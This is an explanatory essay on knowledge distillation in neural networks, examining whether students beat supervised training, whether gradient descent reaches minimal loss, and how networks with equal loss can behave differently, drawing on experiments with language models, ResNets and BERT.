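While developing its Gemma 2 models, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the distilled model performed better. Google also tested students of three sizes. Those trained from scratch had perplexities of 23, 19 and 17 on held-out text, and the advantage of distillation persisted as model size increased.

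*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens without repeating any. Trained on next tokens alone, without a teacher, it had a held-out perplexity of 12.2. Lu and Liu also trained the same student with each of 24 teachers, which differed in size and in the amount of text they had seen. The table shows the percentage by which a selection of these teachers lowered the student's perplexity. The last column is an average over 11 collections of other material, such as legal texts and computer code.

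| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's own perplexity | Improvement on similar text | Improvement on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | 21.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 80 billion | 14.0 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 12.1 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 8.4 | 4.3% | 7.6% |
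| 8 billion | 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% |

The best improvement on similar text was a 4.3 per cent reduction in perplexity, to about 11.7, which corresponds to a fall of 0.044 nats in held-out loss. The same network reached a perplexity of 11.5 with ordinary training on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. Learning from a teacher almost five times the student's size therefore helped slightly less than training on 60 per cent more text.

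Some of the smaller improvements may be luck. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure, so an advantage of 0.1 per cent means little. But the teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, differs from the student only in its random seed, and it still lowered the student's perplexity. Teachers of the student's own size also helped when Lu and Liu repeated the test with three other sizes. So part of the benefit of distillation does not depend on the teacher being better than the student.

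### What the teacher's probabilities add

A good teacher's predictions are less noisy than the training labels. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.7, a network that sees 100 labels can estimate it with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.046. A good teacher gives a figure close to 0.7 every time. The difference is larger in language, because most long passages occur only once in the training data, so the network sees only one continuation of each.

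*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) calculates how much this helps in generalised linear models, a family that includes the one-weight classifier in the first section. The student in the paper's model gets only some of the teacher's inputs. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of case, in which the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and 0.5. Its best prediction for both is 0.6. Each example then changes the weights in proportion to the gap between 0.6 and the target. With labels, the target is 0 or 1 and the squared gap averages 0.24. With a perfect teacher, the target is 0.7 or 0.5 and the squared gap is always 0.01. Both kinds of target average 0.6, so the student ends up at the same weights either way, but by the paper's formula it needs only about a twenty-fourth as many examples from the teacher to get equally close to them.

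They tested the idea on GPT-2, an older language model, with the small version as student and the medium version as teacher. They sorted the training text by how unpredictable its next tokens were. The distilled student needed fewer steps to reach a given held-out loss on every portion of the text. The reduction was largest on the least predictable portions, where labels are noisiest.

On this account, distillation speeds up training but doesn't change the solution it reaches, which fits a finding by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that the advantage disappears with enough data. However, the proof covers models whose loss has a single minimum, and Xie and colleagues note that real networks may settle at worse minima. The proof also doesn't describe the ImageNet experiment, where more passes through the labelled photographs made the network worse.

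**Similarity between classes.** To test how much a teacher's small probabilities can convey, Hinton and colleagues trained a student on handwritten digits with every 3 removed. The student could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. It got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because the number that set its overall tendency to answer "3" was too low. After they raised that number, it got only 14 wrong. Beyer and colleagues trained a student only on pictures of food, each labelled with the teacher's probabilities for breeds of pets. The student then classified about 30 per cent of pets correctly, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing.

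With all the digits present, a small network trained on labels without regularisation made 146 errors on the test set. Adding a larger teacher network's probabilities as a target reduced this to 74, compared with the teacher's 67. Only the teacher had trained on pictures shifted by up to two pixels, so the small network must have learned some of what the teacher gained from them through the probabilities.

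A teacher can also pass on information from data that the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech network on 3 per cent of their recordings. With labels, it reached an accuracy of 67.3 per cent on the training examples and 44.5 per cent on new ones, and they had to stop training early to keep the result from getting worse. When it learned from a teacher's probabilities instead, its accuracy levelled off lower on the training examples, at 65.4 per cent, but much higher on new ones, at 57.0 per cent. The teacher had trained on all the recordings, however, so this is not a fair test of whether the student's 3 per cent of the labels held enough information.

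Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed in 2020 that many images contain several features, any one of which is enough to classify them. A car, for example, has wheels, windows and headlights. A network that learns wheels first can classify nearly all the training photographs of cars. Its loss on those photographs becomes so small that further training does little to teach it headlights, and it memorises the few cars whose wheels are hidden. It then fails on new photographs of cars without visible wheels. Networks with other random starting weights learn other features, so an ensemble of them covers more. If one car's headlights look like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability, and the student can reproduce that probability only by learning something about headlights.

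Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in a simplified network with data built to have this structure. How often real data have it is an empirical question, but an older speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues fits the idea well. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard network classified 58.9 per cent of new speech frames correctly, and averaging the ten networks' predictions raised this to 61.1 per cent. A single network of the same size, trained on both that average and the labels, reached 60.8 per cent. One network therefore had the capacity for most of what the ten had learned together, but ordinary training on the same recordings did not reach that accuracy.

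Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) found that students tend to exaggerate their teacher's confidence, and traced this to gradient descent's bias towards learning steep directions before shallow ones. In the earlier least-squares example, 1,000 steps took the steep weight all the way to its optimum and the shallow one 39 per cent of the way. A student trained for 1,000 steps on that model's outputs again gets all the way on the steep axis, but on the shallow one it covers only 39 per cent of the teacher's 39 per cent, or about 15 per cent of the distance to the optimum. This round of self-distillation has strengthened the bias towards steep directions. That helps if the shallow directions contain mostly noise, which could be one reason why a teacher of the student's own size is useful, but it does harm if they contain part of the real pattern.

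These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably matter in different experiments. Less noise seems the most plausible explanation for language models trained in a single pass, which see few contexts twice. It cannot be the only explanation for image classifiers, since Beyer and colleagues gained almost nothing from fixed soft targets.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

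A more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet. Its test error was 30.24 per cent when it learned from labels alone. With teachers whose own errors were 30.24, 26.70 and 23.85 per cent, its error was 30.57, 30.79 and 30.95 per cent, so every teacher made the student slightly worse.

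The teacher's part of the loss helped at first but began to hurt late in training. Cho and Hariharan suspected that the student was too small to do well on both parts of the loss, and was matching the teacher but fitting the labels less well as a result. They therefore switched the teacher off partway through and finished training on the labels alone. With the same three teachers, the student's error fell to between 29.01 and 29.35 per cent, which was lower than with no teacher. Its cross-entropy on the training labels also fell, from about 0.146 to 0.123. The teachers stayed in the same order, with the least accurate one still producing the best student.

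Their other remedy was to stop training the teacher early. On CIFAR-10, a small student had an error rate of 8.75 per cent without a teacher and 8.76 per cent with a large, fully trained one. When they trained that teacher for 50 passes through the data instead of 200, its error rate rose from 4.3 to 5.4 per cent, but the student's fell to 8.02 per cent. On ImageNet, stopping the teacher early lowered the student's error rate by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

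Cho and Hariharan attributed these results to a gap in capacity, meaning that the large teacher's function lies outside what the small student can represent. Their measurements show only that the student did not match the teacher. A student might be able to represent the function and still fail to find it in the training it gets, and Stanton and colleagues (2021) later reported such failures even between networks of the same size. The long training runs of Beyer and colleagues also suggest caution. After 90 passes, their ResNet-50 was five points behind a much larger teacher, but further training closed most of that gap. This does not refute the capacity explanation for a ResNet-18, which is smaller than a ResNet-50.

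Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) defined supervision complexity as the degree of mismatch between a teacher's outputs and the functions that the student learns easily under gradient descent. In their theory, a student does well on new examples if its teacher is accurate and supervision complexity is low. A teacher usually becomes more accurate during training, but its function also becomes more complex, so an intermediate version can be the best one to learn from. The researchers recommended training the student on the outputs of a series of snapshots of the teacher, starting with the early, simple ones. The theory also helps explain why Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones when the student had only 30 units per layer. Higher temperatures force a student to match even the teacher's most negative logits.

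The same reversal occurs in language models. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher with 8 billion parameters raised the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 4.3 per cent after the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8 per cent after it had trained on 300 billion. A teacher the same size as the student became more useful the longer it trained. On text like the training data, and with most of the weight in the student's loss on the teacher's part, Lu and Liu could predict the student's improvement from the teacher's loss alone, regardless of the teacher's size. This prediction failed on other kinds of text, where a smaller teacher with a higher loss often had the better student.

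## Does distillation show that ordinary training fails to minimise loss?

Turner claimed that a small network taught by a larger one reaches a lower loss than the same network trained on the data to convergence. The experiments in the previous section mostly support this claim for loss on new examples. From this he concluded that training does not minimise loss, but gradient descent operates on the training loss. Whether his conclusion follows depends on how close the training loss is to the loss on new examples. The two can differ greatly in an image classifier trained on the same photographs hundreds of times, and they are nearly equal in a language model trained on each passage once.

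### Networks that see the same examples many times

A large network can memorise the label of every example in a fixed training set. A network that has memorised the label of the dog photograph in the previous section might give "dog" a probability of 0.999, which is a loss of 0.001 nats. The teacher gave "dog" a probability of 0.88, so a student that copied the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.128 nats on that label, more than a hundred times as much. The student could still do better than the memorising network on new photographs.

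If the whole training set looks like this, ordinary training has come very close to the lowest possible training loss, and the student is further from it. The student's held-out loss is then lower because it generalises better. Hinton and colleagues' speech network behaved this way, and Ba and Caruana also thought their teacher helped partly by preventing overfitting.

Such results are a problem for the loss-minimising argument, though they don't show that training fails to minimise loss. The network with the lower training loss predicts worse on new examples. In these cases, the weak step in the argument is the second, from equal loss to equal behaviour.

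A test of Turner's claim on repeated data would have to compare both networks' losses on the training labels, in a setting where neither network can memorise them. Beyer and colleagues' ImageNet experiment might be such a setting, but they compared accuracy on held-out photographs.

### Language models that read each passage once

In single-pass training, training loss and held-out loss are nearly equal, so a distilled student's lower held-out loss is stronger evidence that ordinary training fails to minimise training loss. If a supervised network of the same architecture has a higher loss than the student, its training did not reach the lowest loss that architecture can achieve.

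This could happen because the run was too short, in which case more text would lower the loss. It could also happen because the network reached a point where no amount of further text would change it. Turner wrote about training to convergence, so his claim requires the second explanation.

The gains in language models are small enough for the first explanation to account for them. Lu and Liu's best teacher lowered the held-out loss of a model trained on 50 billion tokens by 0.044 nats. According to the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained on that many tokens is still about 0.25 nats above its infinite-data limit, nearly six times that reduction. The comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to different text. A better test is to train supervised networks and students for much longer and see whether the difference disappears.

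### What happens with enough text

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues ran this test on a large scale. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, repeating some of it in the longer runs. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and each teacher had trained on a different part of the text from its students. All losses are cross-entropies with the actual next token on held-out text.

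From 73 supervised runs, they fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters (not counting the vectors that represent the tokens) after D tokens:

L_sup = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

From 697 distillation runs, they fitted a second formula, in which a student's loss also depends on its teacher's loss, L_T:

L_student = L_T + M × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

M = L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T/(1.315 × L_sup))^11.1]^(−47)

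A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss, so the second formula starts from L_T and adds a term for how far the student falls short. This shortfall shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer. The factor M compares the teacher's loss with L_sup, the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. If the teacher's loss is much lower than L_sup, M is large and the student falls well short of the teacher. The teacher's size and training time affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

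The table applies the two formulas to a student with one billion parameters. The first formula gives a teacher loss of about 2.0 for a model with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 2.2 for a model with 2.5 billion parameters and the same ratio.

| Student's training tokens | 20 billion | 128 billion | 512 billion | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.37 | 2.22 | 2.16 | 2.08 |
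| Distilled, teacher's loss 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| Distilled, teacher's loss 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.09 |

With 20 billion tokens, the better teacher lowers the student's loss by about 0.10 nats. This advantage shrinks to 0.03 nats at 128 billion tokens and 0.01 at 512 billion, then disappears. By 128 billion tokens, the weaker teacher leaves the student with a higher loss than ordinary training would. A student that keeps copying a teacher with a loss of 2.2 ends up near 2.2, although ordinary training on the text would have reached 2.08. None of the distilled students gets below 2.08, so on these figures distillation only speeds up a network's progress to a loss that supervised training would eventually reach.

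Busbridge and colleagues drew the same conclusion. Supervised training matched or beat distillation once the student had enough tokens or compute, and larger students needed more. If the compute for training the teacher also counted, and the teacher was used for only one student, supervised training was the better use of compute. They thought it unsurprising that supervised training catches up, since otherwise distillation would fit the data better than training on it directly. Turner would presumably not accept that premise, but the measurements don't depend on it.

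The formulas predicted the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, or 0.02 nats, so the differences of 0.01 in the last two columns mean little. The shortfall in the second formula is always positive, so the formula cannot describe students that beat their teachers. Some students in these experiments did so when they were larger than the teacher and had enough text.

The last column is the least certain. Busbridge and colleagues checked that, with unlimited data and the best possible teacher, the second formula gives about the same loss as the first for students of 100 million to 100 billion parameters. But they stress that they imposed this limit by hand and that it holds only for certain values of the coefficients, so this agreement is weak evidence that distillation can never find better weights. The measured comparisons up to 512 billion tokens are stronger evidence.

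### Why a good teacher can hold a student back

Any teacher other than the best one for a given student leaves the student's loss above the supervised limit. The reason is obvious when the teacher is too weak. To explain how a teacher can be too good, Busbridge and colleagues used a simple model in which a function is a sum of basic patterns, each with a coefficient, and the overall size of the coefficients is capped.

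Suppose the true function contains four patterns, each with a coefficient of 2, and that the square root of the sum of a model's squared coefficients cannot exceed 2. A teacher that can represent only the first pattern gives it the correct coefficient of 2. A teacher that can represent all four has to shrink each coefficient to 1 to stay within the cap. The second teacher is closer to the true function overall, but a student that can represent only the first pattern learns a coefficient of 2 from the first teacher and 1 from the second. The more accurate teacher therefore produces a less accurate student. Training on the true function would give this student the correct coefficient.

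Busbridge and colleagues found the same reversal in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they gave it more training data. They attributed the reversal to a gap between teacher and student in ability to learn, which includes what each network can represent and how well it can optimise.

### The conflict with the patient teachers

The students of Beyer and colleagues kept improving for thousands of passes and finished well ahead of the best label-trained network. This seems to contradict the finding that supervised training catches up. Busbridge and colleagues discuss the conflict and say they are uncertain what causes it. They list the differences between the two studies:

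- Beyer and colleagues used few images and repeated them many times, whereas the language models read a great deal of text with little repetition.
- An image usually has one right label out of a limited set of classes, whereas a passage of text has many plausible next tokens.
- The networks had different architectures, and Busbridge and colleagues used a scheme for setting learning rates that keeps the best value the same across model sizes.

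Repetition seems the most likely cause. More passes through the same labelled photographs eventually made the label-trained network worse, while the teacher could supply suitable targets for endless new crops and blends. In the language experiments, most of the supervised network's text was new as well, so it had no such disadvantage. Busbridge and colleagues suspect that repetition also explains why earlier researchers found higher temperatures useful, while a temperature of 1 was best for their own students.

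If this is right, the two results are compatible, and neither shows that a network trained to convergence could have reached a lower training loss. Beyer and colleagues' students generalised better from a limited set of photographs, while Busbridge and colleagues' students learned faster from plentiful text. Neither study varied repetition alone, so this remains a conjecture.

The finding that supervised training catches up doesn't show that either method reaches the lowest loss the network is capable of. Busbridge and colleagues argue that this minimum should be the same for both methods, because distillation doesn't change the set of functions a student can represent. That is true, but the estimated limit of 2.08, like Chinchilla's, is extrapolated from ordinary training runs. If some unusual set of weights had a loss of 1.95 and neither method ever found it, both formulas would be the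 same as they are now.

### Better students from the same amount of text

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to show that supervised pretraining misses a lower loss it could reach, but additional training text could easily explain the first result. Lu and Liu found that a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same number of tokens, lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0 per cent. They drew the two models' text from the same collection with different random seeds, so the teacher's text included many passages that the student's did not. The gain is only 0.01 nats, while an extra 30 billion tokens lowered the loss of a supervised model of this size by 0.06 nats.

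Distillation made the loss worse for their largest student, which had 8 billion parameters and learned from smaller teachers. The teacher's probabilities had 40 per cent of the weight in the loss in the run that gave the 4.8 per cent improvement in the table, and 20 per cent in all the other runs. All the networks trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Teacher's parameters | Change in perplexity on similar text | Change in perplexity on other text |
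|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 3.2% worse | 1.4% better |
| 1.7 billion | 1.9% worse | 3.4% better |
| 3.8 billion | 0.6% worse | 4.8% better |

These students do worse on the loss that supervised training reduces than the same network trained without a teacher, but on average they are better at predicting legal texts, computer code and the other kinds of writing that Lu and Liu tested. A teacher can evidently be useful without helping to minimise the loss, which is another reason not to treat every success of distillation as evidence that ordinary training fails to minimise it.

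Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*. All students at each scale started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order. The smaller students had 135 million parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens without repetition, and the teacher had 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary distillation lowered the held-out loss by 0.017 nats compared with next-token training.

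Cai and colleagues then changed the first 30 per cent of training. They blended each pair of neighbouring tokens into one input, weighted 80 to 20, and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions from the same blended input. The rest of the run was ordinary distillation on clean text. The student's final loss was 0.025 nats lower than with ordinary distillation throughout, and 0.042 nats lower than that of the network without a teacher. For a larger student with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, an even blend lowered the final loss by 0.020 nats relative to ordinary distillation, and the gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.021 across three sets of starting weights. This student's loss was about one nat higher while its inputs were blended, but it overtook the ordinarily distilled student just before the halfway point.

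Merging pairs of tokens lets a student read twice as much text in the same number of steps. To check whether the extra text explained the gain, Cai and colleagues repeated the smaller experiment using exactly the text that the ordinary student had read in that stage, and the gain was 0.028 nats. Without a teacher, training on the same scrambled inputs left the network 0.03 nats worse than plain next-token training did.

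To find out what the teacher contributes, Cai and colleagues switched to a different disturbance, which added random amounts of other tokens to each input. Disturbing only the teacher's input kept about 90 per cent of the gain, compared with about a third when they disturbed only the student's. Softening the teacher's predictions on clean text to the same degree of uncertainty gained at most 0.003 nats. They suggest that the disturbance makes the unstable details of the teacher's predictions harder to fit, so the student learns the stable patterns instead.

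This result bears on Turner's question because both students spent the last 70 per cent of training on the same objective and still ended at different losses, so the ordinary student had not reached the lowest loss its architecture allowed, even on the objective it was trained on. But these runs were short. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained on 4.2 billion tokens is about 0.63 nats above its infinite-data limit, which is 15 times the combined gain of 0.042. At that stage, a better route through early training can make a large difference even if a longer run would reach the same result without it.

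Cai and colleagues also trained students for 16 passes through 262 million tokens. Raising the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the held-out loss of ordinary distillation by 0.033 nats. With weight decay at 1.0, adding noise to the inputs lowered the loss by another 0.020 to 0.023 nats. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, so at least the first reduction probably reflects better generalisation.

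### Students that miss a solution known to exist

The evidence so far doesn't show whether a longer run would have found the better weights. A cleaner test is possible when weights with the lowest possible loss are already known. Self-distillation meets this condition because the student has the same architecture as the teacher. With the teacher's weights, the student would match the teacher perfectly, and no predictor could have a lower distillation loss.

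In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran this test with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the student only on the teacher's probabilities for randomly cropped and mirrored photographs. They also replaced batch normalisation, a standard component of the network, because it keeps running averages of its inputs, so two networks with identical weights can give different answers.

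The student's top answer matched the teacher's on 78.95 per cent of the training photographs after 300 passes through them, and on 83.3 per cent after 5,000 passes without weight decay. People usually train such networks for 100 to 500 passes. The last 4,000 passes added about 2 percentage points, so at that rate full agreement would take tens of thousands more. Adam, another widely used training method, did worse than SGD.

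Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start. They mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still ended with a poor distillation loss and often disagreed with the teacher. But at 0.375, the loss fell to its optimal value and the student agreed with the teacher on nearly all the training photographs. Plots of the loss around these solutions showed that the students that had started further from the teacher were in a separate basin, a region of low loss with higher loss between it and the teacher's basin.

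This is the failure Turner described. Limited capacity cannot explain it, since the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. A lack of data cannot explain it either, since the student disagreed with the teacher even on its training photographs. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not help. On new photographs, these students agreed with the teacher 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.2 per cent for students with unrelated starting weights.

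Some networks do learn to match their teachers closely. A small classifier of handwritten digits agreed with an identical teacher on more than 99 per cent of new digits once it had seen enough examples. ResNet-56, a larger relative of ResNet-20, matched its teacher almost perfectly on CIFAR-100 training photographs with only random crops and mirroring. Its agreement fell to 95 per cent when Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 computer-generated images, and to about 60 per cent when they also rotated the photographs, flipped them vertically and changed their colours. So minimisation succeeded when the task was small for the network, and got worse as the network had to fit more distinct inputs.

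Harder training data also had a benefit, because the students that matched their teachers least well on these altered training photographs matched them better on new photographs than some other students did. But with a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks, even the best choice of alterations raised agreement on new photographs to only 86 per cent. Students trained by an entirely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, so a good part of the agreement came from student and teacher both being right.

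Copying another network's exact probabilities is a different problem from predicting labels, because many functions can fit the labels but a student has to reproduce one particular function. Stanton and colleagues call this copying exceptionally difficult, and write that standard deep learning works well without solving its optimisation problem well. The 83.3 per cent therefore does not measure how far a label-trained ResNet-20 is from its lowest label loss.

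Language modelling may resemble the student's problem more than the labelling problem, because the text comes from one particular distribution, there is far too much of it to memorise, and the lowest loss requires the right probability for every continuation. If so, supervised pretraining could well get stuck in the same way. This is an argument from analogy, and the same test is not possible for language modelling because nobody has weights known to have the lowest possible loss on natural text.

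### Better starting points

*Training the Untrainable* (Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) introduced guidance, a method from MIT that comes closer to testing ordinary training. Guidance trains one network to match the internal activity of another, called the guide, whereas distillation matches only the outputs. An article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential*, describes an experiment with deep fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Such networks usually begin to overfit at once.

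The networks first spent a few steps matching a guide network on random noise, then trained normally on the real task. They reached a lower training loss than usual and no longer overfitted in the same way. Noise contains no information about the task, so the improvement cannot come from extra data or better labels. Even an untrained guide can help, although distillation from an untrained teacher fails completely because its outputs are meaningless.

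This is direct evidence on training loss, from the same network on the same task. The network had the capacity for the lower loss, but ordinary training from the usual starting point did not reach it. The department's account gives no figures, however, so the size of the effect is unclear. Deep fully connected networks are also an extreme case, because developers largely avoid them for training badly. The architectures in common use came out of a long search for networks that gradient descent can train, so the gap is probably smaller for them.

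### Why gradient descent can get stuck

Gradient descent can stay above the lowest training loss forever. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) proved this in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with infinitely small steps from very small starting weights. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

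Early in training, the weights are so small that the network's output stays close to zero. During this time, most units turn to point in one of a few directions determined by the data. The weights grow large enough to affect the predictions only afterwards. Because many units do the same thing, the network is simpler than its number of units would suggest, which probably helps it generalise.

The simplicity has a drawback. Suppose a network has a single input x, the right answer is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and every unit has a positive input weight. At x = −1 all the units output zero, and small changes to their weights don't change that. The slope of the loss on that example is therefore zero, so gradient descent never corrects the error, even though one unit with a negative input weight would be enough to fix it.

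Networks start out with units pointing in all directions, which normally prevents this. Boursier and Flammarion showed that the early turning can remove some of the directions a network needs. They constructed a simple dataset on which gradient descent ends at a point where the slope is zero but the loss is above its minimum, even with infinitely many units and unlimited training time.

Gradient descent does provably reach the lowest training loss in sufficiently wide networks with large starting weights, but the weights hardly move and the network learns no useful internal features. Earlier researchers had also proved convergence to the lowest loss from smaller starting weights, for some idealised networks of infinite width. Whether training minimises the loss can thus depend on the scale of the starting weights. The proof of failure covers only one constructed dataset, so we can't infer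 from it how often real networks get stuck.

The table sets out which loss each kind of evidence compares and what one can infer from it.

| Setting | Loss compared | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Many passes, network able to memorise the labels | Held-out loss | The student generalises better; ordinary training may already be near its lowest training loss |
| Single pass, equal number of tokens | Held-out loss, nearly equal to training loss | The supervised run ended above its minimum, perhaps only for want of data |
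| Ample tokens, little repetition (Busbridge and colleagues) | Held-out loss, probably close to training loss | Distillation has no lasting advantage; both methods might still miss better weights |
| Identical student and teacher (Stanton and colleagues) | Distillation loss on the training photographs | Training missed a minimum that was within the network's capacity |
| Brief guidance on noise (MIT) | Training loss | Ordinary training of a badly behaved architecture missed a lower loss |
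| Two-layer ReLU networks (Boursier and Flammarion) | Training loss | Gradient descent can stay above the minimum forever, at least on a constructed dataset |

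## How closely does a given loss fix what a network does?

If networks that finish training with the same loss can behave in many different ways, knowing the loss won't tell us which behaviour to expect. We can use arithmetic to work out how much their behaviour could differ in the worst case, and experiments to measure how much it differs in practice.

### From excess loss to wrong probabilities

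For a given text, let q_i be the true probability that token i comes next and p_i the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss is the sum of −q_i ln p_i over all tokens, which splits into two parts:

expected loss = (sum of −q_i ln q_i) + (sum of q_i ln(q_i/p_i))

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the data, so no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is zero if all the model's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. Its average over all texts in the training distribution is the excess loss. For "She put the keys on the", the entropy was 1.03 nats, and the overconfident predictor had a divergence of 0.23 nats.

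Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a divergence into a limit on errors in probability. Take the set of next tokens whose total probability the model misjudges most, and call the size of that error the distance between the model and the truth. Then

distance ≤ √(divergence/2)

The overconfident predictor gave "table" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, so its distance is 0.30, which is within the inequality's limit of 0.34. A network's average distance over the training distribution is also at most the square root of half its excess loss.

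Chinchilla's estimated excess loss of 0.156 nats allows an average distance of up to 0.28 from the true distribution. For two models with this excess loss, the inequality guarantees only an average distance of at most 0.56 from each other. Guaranteeing an average distance of at most 0.01 from the true distribution would require an excess loss of no more than 0.0002 nats. The guarantee soon disappears for longer passages, because the divergence adds up from token to token. Over 13 tokens it comes to about 2.03 nats, and the limit on the distance exceeds 1, the largest possible distance.

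Real networks probably differ much less than this worst case allows. But an average error of 0.156 nats could come from small errors on every token, or from errors of 5 nats on about 3 per cent of tokens and perfect predictions on the rest.

### Errors too rare to show up in the loss

A predictor that is wrong by 5 nats on a token gives that token a probability about 148 times too low, for example 0.6 per cent instead of 90 per cent. If this happens on one token in 100,000, as in the detective-novel example, it raises the average loss by only 0.00005 nats.

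Nobody would notice a difference this small. In their pretraining experiments with blended and noisy inputs, Cai and colleagues treated differences below about 0.003 nats, 60 times the effect of the rare mistake, as too small to resolve for their smaller models. They measured their larger models more precisely by comparing two models on the same stretches of text, but the standard error was still 0.0003 nats, six times that effect.

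Tokens that make up only one in 100,000 would still appear 150 million times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Training can therefore still correct the mistake, since the slope of the loss is steep whenever such a token comes up. But if two networks have the same measured loss, we can't conclude that they handle these tokens equally well.

Inputs that never occur in the training distribution do not affect the loss. For example, if no training text contains a certain string of nonsense, a network could reply with insults to every question that begins with that string, and its loss would be the same as if it didn't. How a network responds to such inputs depends on its inductive bias.

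### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known experiments on this question date from 2016 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times, each time training it further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

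The accuracy of the 100 networks on new sentence pairs from the same source ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. All the networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On these pairs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The networks varied this much on only one of the test's six main categories and were reasonably consistent on the other five.

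*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later analysis, which showed that networks that handled this category fairly well and networks that failed it were in separate basins of the loss. The two groups had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but averaging the weights of one network from each group would probably give a worse network than either.

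Some variation between runs is only noise, because a network may happen to suit the particular examples in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller BERT, the size that McCoy and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation was real. Noise of this size can't explain a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

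### Image classifiers with the same accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such predictors can still differ a great deal on other data.

They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The ImageNet column uses held-out images from the training distribution. The next four columns use the same photographs with heavy distortions, and ObjectNet shows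 familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Contrast altered | Motion blur | Brightness altered | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) | 60.7 (0.3) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) | 72.3 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

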